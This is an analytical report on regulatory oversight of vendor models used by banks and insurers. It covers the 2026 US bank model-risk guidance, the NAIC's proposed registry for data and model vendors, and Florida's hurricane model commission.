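An examiner visiting this bank would mostly read documents its staff had written: the model's entry in the inventory, the validation report, the decision to restrict the score and any review by internal audit. These documents are still better evidence than the insurers' questionnaires, because a table of predicted and actual defaults shows how the model performed on real customers. The examiner can also ask for the loan records and recalculate the table.

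However, the evidence comes from the bank, which has more reason to look for some errors than others. A bank loses money when a score is too optimistic, so it has reason to look for that error. When a score is too pessimistic about a group of applicants, the bank turns them away and never finds out that they would have repaid. The new definition of model risk may reinforce this bias. Regulators defined it in 2011 as the potential for "adverse consequences" and in 2026 as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Fair lending law still applies, but a validation report written to the new definition could be thorough and still leave out discrimination.

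The regulators use the concept of effective challenge to judge whether validation is substantive. In 2011 they defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed, and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. In its 2026 text, the Federal Reserve similarly asks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change.

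A validator might recommend that 1,200 loans a year go to a loan officer, and the head of lending might object that this will cost money and drive customers away. The challenge is effective if the restriction goes ahead or if the head of lending produces evidence that changes the validator's mind, but not if the bank files the report and does nothing. The 2011 text therefore suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or its use.

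Neither definition includes access. A validator can be expert, independent and influential and still have only the vendor's summary to work from.

The 2026 text also puts less weight on independence, as the law firm Orrick observed in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators now judge validation by the rigor of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure, and have removed the older detail on reporting lines and pay. The new approach makes sense for a bank with only two people who understand statistics. But examiners need more time and expertise to judge rigor than to check a reporting line, which takes minutes.

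### Three limits on the 2026 guidance

The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly differently and says that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the guidance is consistent with the FDIC's wording, since it preserves action against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management.

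If the bank in the example had never compared predictions with defaults, an examiner could criticise it only by connecting the failure to a broken law or an unsafe practice, not merely for departing from the guidance. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC raised the standard for finding a practice unsafe, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Their new rule directs examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. A loss of $528,000 would probably not be material to a bank with $40 billion in assets, even if the faulty score had mispriced loans for more than a thousand customers.

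The agencies also expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, compared with an earlier threshold that Orrick puts at $1 billion. The new guidance generally doesn't cover smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many complex models. But small banks are less likely to have the staff to build their own models, and the 2011 guidance specifically discussed small banks that rely on vendors. It allowed them to do without in-house developers if they chose models that suited their business.

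State examiners may fill part of the gap. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

SR 26-2 covers other AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank bought an AI agent to collect documents from applicants and approve small loans, it would have to rely on its general risk management instead. The tests described above would also need adapting. A credit score is a numerical prediction that the bank can compare with defaults, whereas an agent takes many different actions and may act differently when given the same case twice.

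In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing what it calls "super intelligence", a term that in this document covers AI generally. The OCC (2026) lists 16 areas for examiners to consider, including vendor risk, testing and independent challenge. It advises them to look at consequences rather than technical sophistication, because a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under SR 26-2, a simple rule-based program would not count as a model.

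Under the OCC's framework, a bank that relies on third-party or continuously updated models may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no expectations for banks.

In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to December 2. It does list the agencies' joint request for comment on third-party risk, so it would probably list a joint request on AI too.

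Canada's federal financial regulator has taken a different course with Guideline E-23, which includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, has no $30 billion threshold, and covers third-party models. Institutions are to scale their controls to their size and to each model's risk. The guideline is due to take effect in May 2027, so its results are still unknown.

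### The argument over flexibility

The agencies had reasons to loosen the rules. Orrick reports that banks had spent heavily on validation cycles and documentation, and that industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that the 2011 guidance was being applied more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually. A bank that uses one model to approve loans and another to forecast how much cash its branches need can sensibly spend more time on the first.

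Banks also argue that they cannot force a dominant vendor to share what it withholds. According to the American Fintech Council (2026), several trade groups published a report asking regulators to accommodate the practical limits banks face with large cloud and AI providers. Detailed rules for generative AI might also soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled this, but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

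Critics think the agencies have left too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that bankers must work out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for supervisory criticism, warning that it could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

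Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the lack of new rules. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have tools they can use. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing.

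Flexibility is easier to defend for the bank's own work than for the vendor's evidence. A bank can reasonably decide how often to test a low-risk model, but it depends on the vendor for the vendor's test results and a description of the training data. The agencies no longer tell banks to expect those test results.

### When every bank tests the same model

Even if every bank validates a vendor's model carefully, they can all miss the same fault, partly because each bank's sample is small. Suppose 40 small banks use the same credit score, and each has 150 loans in the band where the vendor predicts 4% defaults but the true rate is 6%. A typical bank would expect 6 defaults and see 9. Even if the 4% prediction were right, a bank would see 9 or more about one time in seven, so it would have little reason to investigate. Across all 40 banks there would be about 360 defaults instead of the predicted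 240, a gap far too large to be chance, but nobody would see it without pooling the banks' results.

If the vendor built the score during years of low unemployment and every bank tested it in similar years, even larger samples would not show how it performs in a recession. Benchmarking against other scores may not help either if those scores come from the same credit records.

The guidance asks banks to consider aggregate risk, including risk from models that share data or assumptions, but each bank can do this only for its own models. Dependence on shared vendors is likely to grow as banks buy more general-purpose AI. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes banks' heavy reliance on outside companies for foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run, and compares it to their dependence on cloud providers. A regulator that collected validation results by vendor and model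 version could find some shared faults without seeing any code.

### Powers over the vendor itself

The Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies directly examine certain services that vendors perform for banks, much as if the banks performed them themselves. The OCC uses this power, often together with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (OCC, 2026). One examination can serve many client banks, and it does not depend on the audit rights in any bank's contract.

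The Act's reach over AI models is less certain. A vendor that calculates scores on its own servers resembles a traditional service provider more than a vendor that licenses software for the bank to run does. So far the agencies have given more attention to core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account and payment systems. In September 2026 they issued a statement on supervising some of these companies' services to community banks. According to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026), the agencies said that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on vendors.

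Britain and the European Union have newer powers. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms, demand information and direct it to act. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities can designate critical technology providers, inspect them and make recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to stop using a provider that ignores a recommendation.

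These powers solve part of the access problem, but the UK and EU laws mainly concern operational resilience, which is a service's ability to keep running and recover from an attack or breakdown. An inspector could find that a vendor has excellent backup systems and learn nothing about its score's errors on borrowers with short credit histories. To find those errors, a regulator would need to examine the model or combine results from the banks that use it, as well as have the right to enter the vendor's building. A credit-score vendor may also be too small to count as critical, even if dozens of banks use its model.

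The FDIC is exploring another way to avoid duplicated work. According to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), it wants an independent body to help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines on third-party risk. A small bank could then rely on an assessor with more resources than the bank could afford alone. But if the assessor missed a fault, every bank that relied on the certificate would miss it too, unless it kept checking the model against its own borrowers.

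## US insurance: a proposed registry for model vendors

Federal bank agencies can examine some vendors directly, but state insurance regulators generally can't. In 2025, an NAIC working group began looking for another way to reach vendors. Its chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, planned to draft a framework with three states. The main goal was to give regulators access to vendors' data and models so they could properly regulate how insurers use them, according to NOLHGA (2025), a national body for the state funds that protect life and health policyholders when an insurer fails.

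### Why going through insurers was not enough

The NAIC's model bulletin lets an insurer buy from a vendor that refuses audits, so how much the insurer learns about the model depends on its bargaining power. An insurer that provides a tenth of a vendor's revenue can probably get test results written into the contract, while one with 20,000 policies will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

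The industry acknowledges this imbalance. In *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, a letter from the ACLI, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) told the working group that smaller insurers have less leverage over vendors. They used this to argue against compulsory registration, because a small insurer couldn't persuade a reluctant vendor to register and might lose the product altogether.

Going through insurers is also slow. If 14 insurers in a state use the same score, the regulator has to ask all 14 to find that out, and then has to question the vendor through insurers that may not understand the answers.

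### From compulsory registration to a voluntary registry

On December 9, 2025, the working group published its first draft, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*. It would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their models or data for anything that directly affects consumers, such as pricing, claims or fraud detection. Full registration would have required approval of the vendor's governance program, but the draft left a blank where the approver would be named.

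Trade associations objected in February 2026. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) wrote that few proposals in recent years had worried its members as much. It expected many vendors to stop serving insurers rather than register, and the rest to raise their prices. It also warned that if a data supplier refused to register, an insurer might have to retire or rebuild every model that used the supplier's data. APCIA said the definitions were so broad that "data" might include police reports and newspaper articles.

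The American InsurTech Council, whose supporters include more than 120 startups and technology developers, argued that large vendors could easily absorb the fixed costs of registration but small ones would have to leave the market, making insurers dependent on fewer companies. It wanted regulators to concentrate on insurers, over whom they already have authority. It also wanted exemptions for vendors that serve only a few insurers, get less than a quarter of their business from insurance, or hold certain information-security certificates.

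The exemption for vendors with few clients makes sense, because a fault in their models would affect fewer people. The other two exemptions are harder to defend. Some of the world's largest technology companies earn far less than a quarter of their revenue from insurance, no matter how many insurers use their models, and a security certificate does not show whether a price is fair.

Health insurers' associations were less uniformly opposed to the registry. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association welcomed a more consistent framework but wanted a narrower one. AHIP, another of these associations, asked for an exemption for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose developers would probably not bother to register with insurance regulators.

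Several commenters also questioned the legal basis. The ACLI knew of no insurance code that would allow such a registration system, and APCIA couldn't tell whether the framework was meant to become a model law, a bulletin or something else. The ACLI suggested a voluntary scheme that would recognise vendors for their AI policies without judging individual models.

The working group moved in that direction. In March, according to NAIC minutes (2026), Lapham reported that members had agreed to start with pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and that "registry" was a better word than "registration". The second draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), followed in July.

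| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any insurance function with direct consumer impact | Pricing and underwriting of property and casualty insurance, as a first phase |
| Registration | Required before insurers use the product | Voluntary but encouraged |
| Approval of the vendor's governance program | Required for full registration | No approval step |
| Who signs the yearly attestation | A senior officer | A senior leader with technical expertise and authority over governance |
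| Consumers' records | Vendors let consumers see and correct them | Vendors explain how consumers can do so |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may bar insurers from using the model | The same, extended to data |

The ACLI got the voluntary registration it had asked for, but not the removal of data vendors. The narrower scope covers the home insurer's score but not the claims-triage model, even though a claims model can affect a customer as much as a price does.

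On August 12 the working group heard from people who had commented on the July draft. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) mentions no vote and no change to the text. AAIS, which provides policy forms and rating information to insurers, said after the meeting that there were still practical questions about how a voluntary framework would work. In October the working group's web page, the NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026), still listed no draft newer than July's. The group reopened comments at its November meeting, so the framework was still a proposal in early December. It is unclear whether the version then open for comment differs from the July draft.

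Consumers would learn little directly from the registry. APCIA had called the December rule on correcting records unworkable, because vendors don't know who an insurer's customers are and customers don't know which vendors hold their data. An explanation of how to correct a record is of little use to a customer who doesn't know whom to ask. The registry could solve this by publishing which vendors each insurer uses, but the NAIC would treat everything vendors submit as confidential.

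### How the July draft would work

Suppose a vendor computes a roof-condition score from aerial photographs and sells it to home insurers, who use it to set premiums. If the vendor registers, it submits its ownership structure, the names of responsible officers, a list of the insurers that have bought the score, and a description of its governance program. The description covers the model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. The vendor also has to show, among other things, where its data came from and how it finds and fixes gaps in the data.

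The vendor also promises to answer regulators' questions within set times, which the draft doesn't specify. On request, it should provide its test results, including any tests for bias, and a log of changes to the model. If the roof score uses a second company's estimate of local storm damage, that estimate counts as data and the second company as a data vendor. This partly addresses a gap in the NAIC's questionnaire for insurers, which can miss models hidden inside other models.

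The vendor has to notify the registry when it materially changes or retires the score. A regulator could learn from these notices that an old test no longer covers the version in use. But the draft doesn't define "material", so the vendor is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. The draft also gives regulators access to the registry but doesn't mention insurers, who need the same notices to know when to retest the score.

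Each state's regulator could see which vendors supply insurers there and which insurers buy from each one. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a regulator who sees that 14 insurers use the roof score can compare complaints across all 14. If some vendors don't register, regulators can fill many of the gaps from the questionnaire, in which insurers name the vendors of their high-risk models. An unregistered vendor that several insurers name would be an obvious company to question.

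State open-records laws apply to the states but not to the NAIC. If a vendor marks material as confidential, the NAIC will share it only with states that have the authority to keep it secret, and some states may need new laws to qualify. AHIP had warned that the usual secrecy for examinations doesn't extend to vendors, and that in most states filings with the insurance department are public records.

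Insurers would still have to do their own checks on vendors, and the NAIC did not design the registry as a licensing system, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. Insurers would also have to validate the score on their own business and secure contractual access to the information they need. The July draft helps the regulator more than small insurers, because the vendor promises to answer the regulator's questions but not those of an insurer with 20,000 policies.

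### A vendor that refuses

Suppose complaints about roof surcharges in one state cluster in a few older neighbourhoods. The regulator asks the vendor for its bias tests and the share of its training photographs that came from such areas. The vendor refuses, citing trade secrets.

A registered vendor has broken a promise, but the draft sets no fine for that, and an unregistered vendor never made the promise. Either way, the regulator can turn to the 14 insurers. Three large ones have a contractual right to see test reports, and they give the regulator a summary. The other 11 have only the vendor's marketing material and their own claims records, which show whether low-scoring roofs led to more claims but not what data the vendor used to train its model.

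The regulator's remaining option under the draft is to prohibit all 14 insurers from using the score. This sanction applies whether or not the vendor registered. Registering brings extra duties and little reward, because insurers still have to do their own checks. AHIP had suggested a stronger incentive, under which insurers could use approved vendors without further review but would face more scrutiny if they used others. That would attract vendors, but insurers would give up their own testing, which may be the only test of the score on their customers.

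A ban would burden the insurers more than the vendor's refusal to answer the letter did. They would have to set new prices, file them with the state where its law requires, and explain the changes to customers. The three large insurers might replace the score with their own models, while some small ones would go back to pricing by roof age. A homeowner with an old but sound roof could then pay more.

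The dispute might end with the vendor filing its documents directly with the state and keeping them from the insurers. More than half the states already allow direct filing of models for personal insurance, according to the American InsurTech Council, which proposed that the rest do the same. This compromise depends on the state being able to keep the documents secret. If it can't, the vendor has a good reason to refuse, and the state would do better to change its confidentiality law than to ban the score.

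### What the vendor's signature adds

Every year, a senior leader at each registered vendor would sign an attestation that the governance program is in place and effective, and that the data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them for pricing and underwriting.

Nobody outside the vendor has to check either claim, so the attestation alone gives no assurance. The leader who signs it may be lying or may be unaware of a fault that staff missed.

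Suppose 800 of 1,000 vendors have sound models, and 99% of those 800 sign an attestation, compared with 95% of the other 200. The regulator would receive 982 signed attestations, 792 of them from vendors with sound models. A signature would therefore raise its confidence that a vendor's model is sound only from 80% to 81%. Of the 18 vendors that declined to sign, 10 would have unsound models, so a refusal would be much stronger evidence than a signature.

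If registration is voluntary, a vendor's absence from the registry is weaker evidence that its model is unsound. Vendors may stay out because of the cost, because insurance is a small part of their business, or because their lawyers worry about open-records requests. If 300 vendors with sound models and 100 with unsound ones stayed out for such reasons, three quarters of the absent vendors would have sound models, only slightly less than the share in the market as a whole.

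Whether the score complies with the law also depends partly on how insurers use it. One insurer might add 5% to the premium for a low score, while another might refuse to insure the house. The vendor's leader would be vouching that the score complies in both cases, possibly without having seen either insurer's rules. A statement that the vendor had tested the score for specified kinds of bias, with the results attached, would be narrower but easier to check.

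The attestation still has some value. The person who signs must have both technical expertise and the authority to approve governance, which makes it harder to blame a junior employee later. A careful signer will also ask staff for evidence first. The attestation would be more useful if regulators asked a random sample of vendors each year for the tests behind it. The draft already lets regulators request those tests but doesn't require them to.

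### Can loss of market access replace legal authority?

A state that cannot order a vendor to answer can still make refusal expensive by threatening a ban. Suppose the roof-score vendor earns $2 million a year in the state and estimates that answering would cost it $1.5 million, including the risk that its method leaks. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the state will impose a year-long ban, refusing costs it $500,000 on average, which is less than the cost of answering, so it refuses. If ten similar states make the same request and one answer would satisfy them all, refusing costs $5 million on average, and the vendor has good reason to answer.

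States have much more leverage over vendors together than separately, provided they ask the same questions, which a shared registry could help them do. But the July draft lets each state decide when to request information and whether to ban a product, so a vendor could reasonably expect only a few states to act.

The threat of a ban is also weakest against the vendors whose faults could affect the most people. A state can ban a startup's score without much disruption, and the startup may not survive the loss. If most of the state's home insurers depend on one vendor, a ban would disrupt the whole market, so the vendor knows that the regulator will hesitate. A developer of general-purpose models may barely notice the loss of its insurance customers. APCIA expects the vendors with the most advanced AI models to be among the least likely to register.

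The NAIC is considering a similar threat against credit rating agencies, whose ratings help determine how much capital insurers must hold against their investments. *NAIC Report* (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to test agencies' ratings and to stop accepting those of an agency whose problems persist. At the August meeting, the NAIC group responsible acknowledged that regulating the agencies themselves is the job of the federal securities regulator. Commenters warned that removing an agency could disrupt the market, much as a ban on a popular score could. But the NAIC keeps a list of agencies whose ratings it accepts, so an agency could lose its place there, whereas the July draft gives registered model vendors no comparable status.

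A regulator still needs some legal authority to make a credible threat, though over the insurer rather than the vendor. A regulator who reviews rates can reject one that the insurer cannot justify, and an insurer that knows too little about the roof score may be unable to justify its surcharge. Banning the score for every insurer because the vendor didn't reply is a bigger step. An insurer with good claims data could argue that its own prices are sound whatever the vendor has withheld. The NAIC acknowledges that some states can evaluate only an insurer's rates and may not be able to approve a vendor's model separately. Regulators in those states would review the model as part of the insurer's filing, and the insurer would again have to defend a model whose details only the vendor knows.

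## Florida's hurricane models: experts inspect what the public cannot see

Florida has partly solved this problem for hurricane models. In 1995, after Hurricane Andrew had caused heavy losses and several insurers had failed, the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge the computer models that insurers use to price hurricane risk. Experts working for the Commission visit the vendor, read the code and watch the model run. They keep the vendor's secrets, but the Commission votes in public, and insurers can justify hurricane charges only with a model that has passed. The process is probably the most detailed and rigorous of its kind in the country, according to *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, a Federal Reserve working paper (Heitfield, 2026).

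### Why insurers can't rely on their own claims

Catastrophe models estimate losses from events too rare to price from past claims. Most have three parts. The hazard module simulates many storms, based on records of Atlantic hurricanes going back to the 1850s, and calculates the wind speed at each property. The vulnerability module converts wind speed into damage, based on the building's construction. The financial module applies deductibles and policy limits to calculate what the insurer would pay. Averaging over all the simulated years gives the expected annual loss, which insurers call the loss cost.

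A bank learns within a year or two whether a credit score works, but an insurer may wait decades to learn whether a hurricane model does. Suppose one model puts the chance of a severe hurricane in a town at 2% a year and another puts it at 4%. The town would have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a storm if the first model were right and a 29% chance if the second were, so even 30 years without one would be weak evidence for either model.

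A regulator can learn little about a hurricane model from outcomes, so it has more to gain from inspecting the model itself. There are also few models to inspect, since building one takes meteorologists, engineers, statisticians and actuaries. As of late 2025, Florida had accepted hurricane models from five companies and one public university.

### From submission to vote

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The latest set, in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), has 38 standards covering general matters, meteorology, statistics, building vulnerability, actuarial science and computing. The Commission added three standards and significantly revised 31 others, and vendors had a year to prepare.

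A vendor must explain in writing how its model meets each standard and fill in forms with the model's results, including loss costs by ZIP code. The vendor's own experts sign certifications for each group of standards. The Commission publishes the final submission of every model it accepts, except for the forms it lets vendors treat as trade secrets.

The Commission first looks for deficiencies, which are gaps or errors in the required documents. If the vendor misses the deadline for correcting them, the review ends and the vendor must wait for the next set of standards. The Commission treats doubts about whether the model is theoretically sound as "issues", which the vendor can discuss with the inspectors in private. If the Commission wants an answer in public, it must ask every vendor the same question, so that none has to reveal more than its competitors.

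The inspectors are called the Professional Team. In November 2025 the team had 11 members from meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science. The State Board of Administration, which houses and funds the Commission, selects and hires them, so vendors do not choose their own inspectors.

On site, the team can see the code, the data and any trade secret behind the submission, as well as new insurance claims and engineering tests that the vendor has received since the last review. The vendor has to run the model under the team's supervision, partly to prevent the vendor from quietly recalibrating it to give good results. The team may tell the vendor that the model does not meet a standard, but not how to fix the problem. If the vendor can't fix it during the visit, it can request another visit.

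The Commission makes the decision, but the team's members may not share the vendor's secrets with it. Instead, the vendor presents selected secrets to the Commission in a closed meeting, and the team confirms that the material matches what it saw on site. Staff record the meeting, and the vendor collects everyone's notes before they leave. Commission members who want to see more can ask to join the site visit.

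The Commission then votes in public, by roll call. A model must meet every standard to be accepted, though the vendor has 30 days to appeal a rejection. For the current round, submissions were due at the start of November 2026. The visits run from January to April 2027 and the votes from May to July. Acceptance will last until November 2029.

The Commission was the weak point in late 2025 because five of its 12 seats were vacant. It had exactly the seven members it needs for a vote, so a single absence would have prevented one. The vacant seats were for experts in statistics, meteorology, computer systems and insurance finance, and for an actuary from the industry. Three of the five had been filled in January, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Members* (2025). Florida's chief financial officer appoints all five, and their terms end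 when that officer's term does. The Professional Team still covered most of the missing fields, but the voting members were less able to question what they heard.

### A test with imaginary houses

Standard A-8, for example, concerns whether the losses a model estimates vary logically with risk. To show compliance, the vendor runs its model on a list of imaginary buildings supplied by the Commission.

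One set contains the same wooden house with six deductibles, from zero to $10,000. Another varies only the year of construction, from 1980 to 2019. A third compares weak, medium and strong buildings. The weak wooden house was built in 1980 and has a gable roof and unprotected windows, while the strong one was built in 2007 and has a hip roof, metal straps and protected windows. The vendor also plots the strong house's loss cost against its distance from the coast.

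The team receives results for the new model and the version already in use. If the strong house had higher expected losses than the weak one at the same location, the team would have good reason to look for an error. The vendor can treat the results as secret, and the Commission then discusses them in the closed meeting.

This is a good use of black-box testing, because the Commission chooses the inputs and every vendor gets the same ones. But it mostly tests whether a model ranks risks in the right order, so a model that doubled every loss would pass. Other standards address the size of the losses, including one on reproducing losses from known hurricanes. Vendors also compare their results with claims from Citizens, Florida's state-run insurer.

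### When the model changes

An acceptance covers one version of a model. If a vendor finds that its clients are using a model that differs from the accepted one, it must tell the Commission without delay. The response depends mainly on how much the difference changes the results.

| Change | First reviewed by | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New software platform, same Florida results | Chair and at least two team members | Vendor may use it for up to 60 days while waiting for approval |
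| Model update, same Florida results | Chair and at least three team members | Acceptance continues if they agree |
| Discovered difference, no effect on losses | Chair and at least three team members | Vendor documents it |
| Discovered difference of up to 1% in a ZIP code's loss cost | Chair and at least three team members, then the Commission | Vendor has 14 days to correct the model or face suspension |
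| Discovered difference of more than 1% in any ZIP code | Chair and at least three team members, then the Commission | Immediate suspension; withdrawal if not corrected within 60 days |

The lighter routes are used often. The Commission's list of accepted models (2026) shows one Moody's hurricane model on three successive software releases, dated May 20, June 29 and August 12, with the same version and build number each time. An August 2025 acceptance letter published by the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) covers the same build on an earlier release. Because the part that calculates Florida's losses stayed fixed, Moody's could update its software often without a full review.

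The Commission relies on the vendor's word for much of this. When a vendor says an update changes nothing, it certifies that it has compared the results, and it has to submit the comparison only if the chair asks. The team could catch a false certificate at the next full review, but that may be two years away.

### What acceptance settles in a rate filing

Vendors cooperate because of two provisions in section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (Florida Senate, 2025). One makes acceptance valuable by requiring insurers to use accepted methods or models for hurricane losses when they ask the state to approve their prices. Insurers "may not modify or adjust" the accepted versions, and they can keep using a model for 120 days after its acceptance expires.

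The other provision exempts trade secrets in hurricane models from the state's laws on public records and open meetings. Before 2005, when the legislature created the exemption, vendors refused to discuss their secrets at the Commission's meetings because competitors could attend or read the transcript. The exemption also covers secrets that vendors give to the insurance regulator or to the state's insurance consumer advocate, who sits on the Commission. Some states may have to pass a similar exemption for the NAIC's proposed registry.

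The insurance regulator, not the Commission, decides whether a rate is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The regulator can also object that an insurer applied an accepted model wrongly, for example by entering old houses as new ones. But the legislature wanted insurers to use the Commission's standards unless such an error is shown, so the regulator has little room to reject a filing because it distrusts the model.

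The regulator has its own model to compare with the vendors'. The state paid Florida International University to build it, and the law (reproduced by FindLaw) lets insurers use it and see all its assumptions. The regulator is the model's main client, but the university says in its *Florida Public Flood Loss Model* (2025) that neither the regulator nor the industry influenced its development. The model had cost $2.7 million by 2006, when Claims Journal (2006) reported that it had estimated the losses from Hurricane Wilma at $7 billion, compared with actual losses of $6.9 billion and private estimates of $2 billion to $12 billion. One storm is weak evidence that the public model was better, but the wide range of private estimates shows why a regulator would want another estimate.

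Acceptance is also limited to residential property in Florida. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association uses models from four companies, according to its *Commercial Memo 2026* (2026), and all four have accepted models in Florida. Florida's acceptance suggests that the companies are competent, but it is weak evidence that their models accurately estimate losses to commercial buildings in Texas.

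### Accepted models that disagree

Heitfield's comparison of seven models approved for use in 2021 is the best evidence of how much assurance acceptance provides. The models tended to identify the same ZIP codes as riskiest, but their estimates of the risk there differed. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest projections were similar to the average projections for the next quarter down. The vendors had substantially the same data, so Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to their assumptions and judgement.

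Disagreement puts a floor under the error even when nobody knows the right answer. If the lowest and highest estimates are *a* and *b*, then whatever the true value is, at least one of them is wrong by at least this fraction of it:

$$\frac{b-a}{b+a}$$

Suppose two accepted models estimate the annual loss on a house at $4 and $8 per $1,000 of insured value. At least one must be wrong by a third or more, but the insurer can't learn which one from the Commission's review.

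Florida's statute requires hurricane models to be accurate but does not define "accurate". The Commission takes it to mean that a model meets its standards and gives scientifically acceptable projections. This is sensible for events that nobody can predict, but a homeowner who hears that the state found a model accurate will probably think the finding means more than that.

Accepted models can also produce conflicting results over time. The Commission had already accepted many versions of a model from RMS, now part of Moody's, when it accepted a new one in 2011. Many insurers had retreated from the coast because they thought inland houses were safer, and the new version cast doubt on that assumption, Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

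Disagreement between the models may cost homeowners money. Heitfield finds that premiums are higher where the models disagree more, after controlling for expected losses and other factors. He estimates that if the disagreement in 2021 had been 10% smaller, a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90 a year. He suggests that insurers may charge extra when they are unsure of the risk, or may "cherry pick" the accepted model that best supports a higher price. The Commission reviews each model separately, which does nothing to prevent cherry-picking.

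The state's catastrophe fund, which reimburses insurers after large hurricanes, combines models in a way that makes it harder to cherry-pick a result. According to Paragon Strategic Solutions' *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026), it ranks the results of six accepted models from lowest to highest and gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Suppose the six models put the expected annual loss on one house at $600, $800, $900, $1,100, $1,300 and $1,900. The fund's weights would give $1,040, whereas an insurer that chose the highest model could argue for $1,900. A Florida Senate bill proposed that the fund use a plain average instead, which would raise the result to $1,100 in this example by giving the most extreme models more influence.

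The Commission's report does not show how often the Commission stops a bad model, because it lists the models accepted since 1996 but not those that were rejected or that vendors withdrew. Applied Research Associates had models accepted under every set of standards from 1999 to 2021 but is missing from the 2023 list, with no reason given. Vendors can correct faults during the visit, so a low rejection rate would not prove that the review is lax. The number and size of those corrections would be better evidence of how strict it is.

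### Objections to the secrecy

Some critics think the arrangement gives consumers false comfort. In the newspaper investigation *Insurers’ computer models deeply flawed*, St. John reported experts' warnings that much of the models' output is wrong, subjective or open to manipulation. She added that only one outside body scrutinized the models, a commission that had sworn to keep most of what it saw secret.

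The Commission argues that it would see less of the models if its review were more open. Vendors have been willing to reveal all their secrets, but only if they keep control of the material. A consumer advocate also sits on the Commission, but can't repeat what is said in the closed meeting.

Outsiders have used the material the Commission publishes to check its work. Pielke (2012) described how the researcher Jessica Weinkle compared vendors' filings and found, without needing the code, that several models had apparently doubled the probability of a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida. Heitfield's comparison also relied on material that vendors had submitted for review.

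Weinkle's broader criticism is that experts can't settle these disputes by inspecting models more closely. In her doctoral thesis, *The Prediction Racket* (2013), she argued that Florida's decision makers turn to models to reduce uncertainty and end up describing ever more risk. In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017), she and Pielke challenge the idea that science can supply one true measure of risk that should determine the price. The divergence among accepted models supports their doubt that science can supply such a measure. The state still has to approve some price, though, and a reviewed model with published results is easier to challenge than an unreviewed one.

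### What would carry over to machine learning

The legal design doesn't depend on the technology. A state could require insurers to use only reviewed claims or pricing models, protect vendors' secrets by law, and hire its own inspectors. The common test cases would carry over too. For example, a regulator could check every vendor's model to confirm that an extra missed payment does not improve a credit score.

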